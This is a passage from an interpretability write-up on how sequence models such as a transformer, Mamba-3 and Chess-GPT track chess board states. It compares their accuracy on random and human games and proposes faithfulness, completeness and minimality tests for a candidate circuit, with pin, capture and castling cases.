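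The results on random games of normal length are the most useful for interpreting a circuit. The six-layer transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without error, but only 76.6% of these random ones. Memorised games can't explain the difference, because the network still got 99.95% of states right on human openings and continuations that never occurred in training. Unfamiliar moves can't explain it either, because all 1,968 source-and-target combinations in the random test also occur in the training games. The most likely explanation is that the network relies partly on patterns common in human play, even though its training rewarded only the correct state.

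Accuracy on the full-length random games falls steeply as they go on:

| Single moves played | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| 80–100 | 89.75 | 86.50 | 96.01 | 95.07 |
| 160–180 | 79.95 | 80.17 | 88.99 | 86.80 |
| 240–260 | 72.82 | 82.01 | 88.26 | 13.23 |
| 320–340 | 37.61 | 34.53 | 46.44 | 1.25 |
| 400–420 | 0.04 | 14.34 | 20.74 | 0.00 |

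The three recurrent networks also collapse, although their designers gave them more powerful state updates than a transformer has, so the theorem may not explain the transformer's collapse. Unfamiliar game lengths are probably a large part of the cause. A state counts as wrong if a move counter is wrong, and the counters rarely get so high in human games. In the full-length random games, the largest Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right in 87% of states but the counters right in only 66%. The transformer got the squares right in 81% and the counters right in 85%, so it made mistakes about the pieces more often than about the counters.

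More expressive updates did help within the same family. Mamba-3 beat its less expressive predecessor, Mamba-2, by 3 to 13 percentage points on random games of normal length. But all these networks had an easier task than Chess-GPT, so Chess-GPT's accuracy on random games could be considerably lower.

### What a proposed circuit would have to pass

Suppose that someone proposes a circuit for Chess-GPT, consisting of certain heads and MLP neurons that find the moving piece and empty its origin square. The circuit should first work on its own. The researcher replaces every component outside it with that component's average over many games and measures how much of the normal behaviour remains:

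$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *m* could be the share of moves after which a probe shows the true origin as empty and the other candidate squares as still occupied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full network scores 98%, the network with everything averaged out scores 20%, and the circuit alone scores 90%. Then *F* is about 0.90. The Othello thesis shows why the baseline matters, since its selected neurons would have looked partly successful without a comparison with keeping no neurons at all.

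If the circuit is complete, removing it from the otherwise intact network should leave the knight on f3 in the network's representation of the board after "Nd2", without disturbing the rest of the board. If the network still represents f3 as empty, it has a backup or duplicate that the circuit leaves out.

A circuit could pass both tests by including almost everything. The researcher therefore also has to try removing parts of the circuit while it runs alone. If half of it can be removed without hurting performance, it was too large. Removing one part at a time isn't enough, because if two heads do the same job, each will seem unnecessary as long as the other remains.

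The remaining components may still include thousands of neurons. A short description of how these neurons are organised would be more useful than a list of them. A researcher could test such a description by working out the rules for knights on White's half of the board, using them to predict which neurons handle the corresponding moves on Black's half, and checking whether those neurons do.

The circuit also has to hold up in positions where simple habits give the wrong answer. Each kind needs a separate score.

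| Case | Example | Correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Pin | 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2 | Empty g1 and keep the knight on c3 |
| Capture | 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 a6 3.Nc3 b6 4.Nxd5 | Empty c3 and replace Black's pawn on d5 with the knight |
| Castling | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Ba4 Nf6 5.O-O Be7 6.Re1 | Empty f1 and keep the rook on a1 |
| Late game | A knight move after turn 60, when both knights have moved several times | Empty the square the knight last reached |

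The circuit should be tested on late positions from random legal games as well as human ones, all written in correct PGN and short enough to fit in Chess-GPT's context window. If the full network tracks the random games well but the circuit doesn't, the circuit relies on patterns in human play and lacks whatever the network uses when those patterns don't hold.
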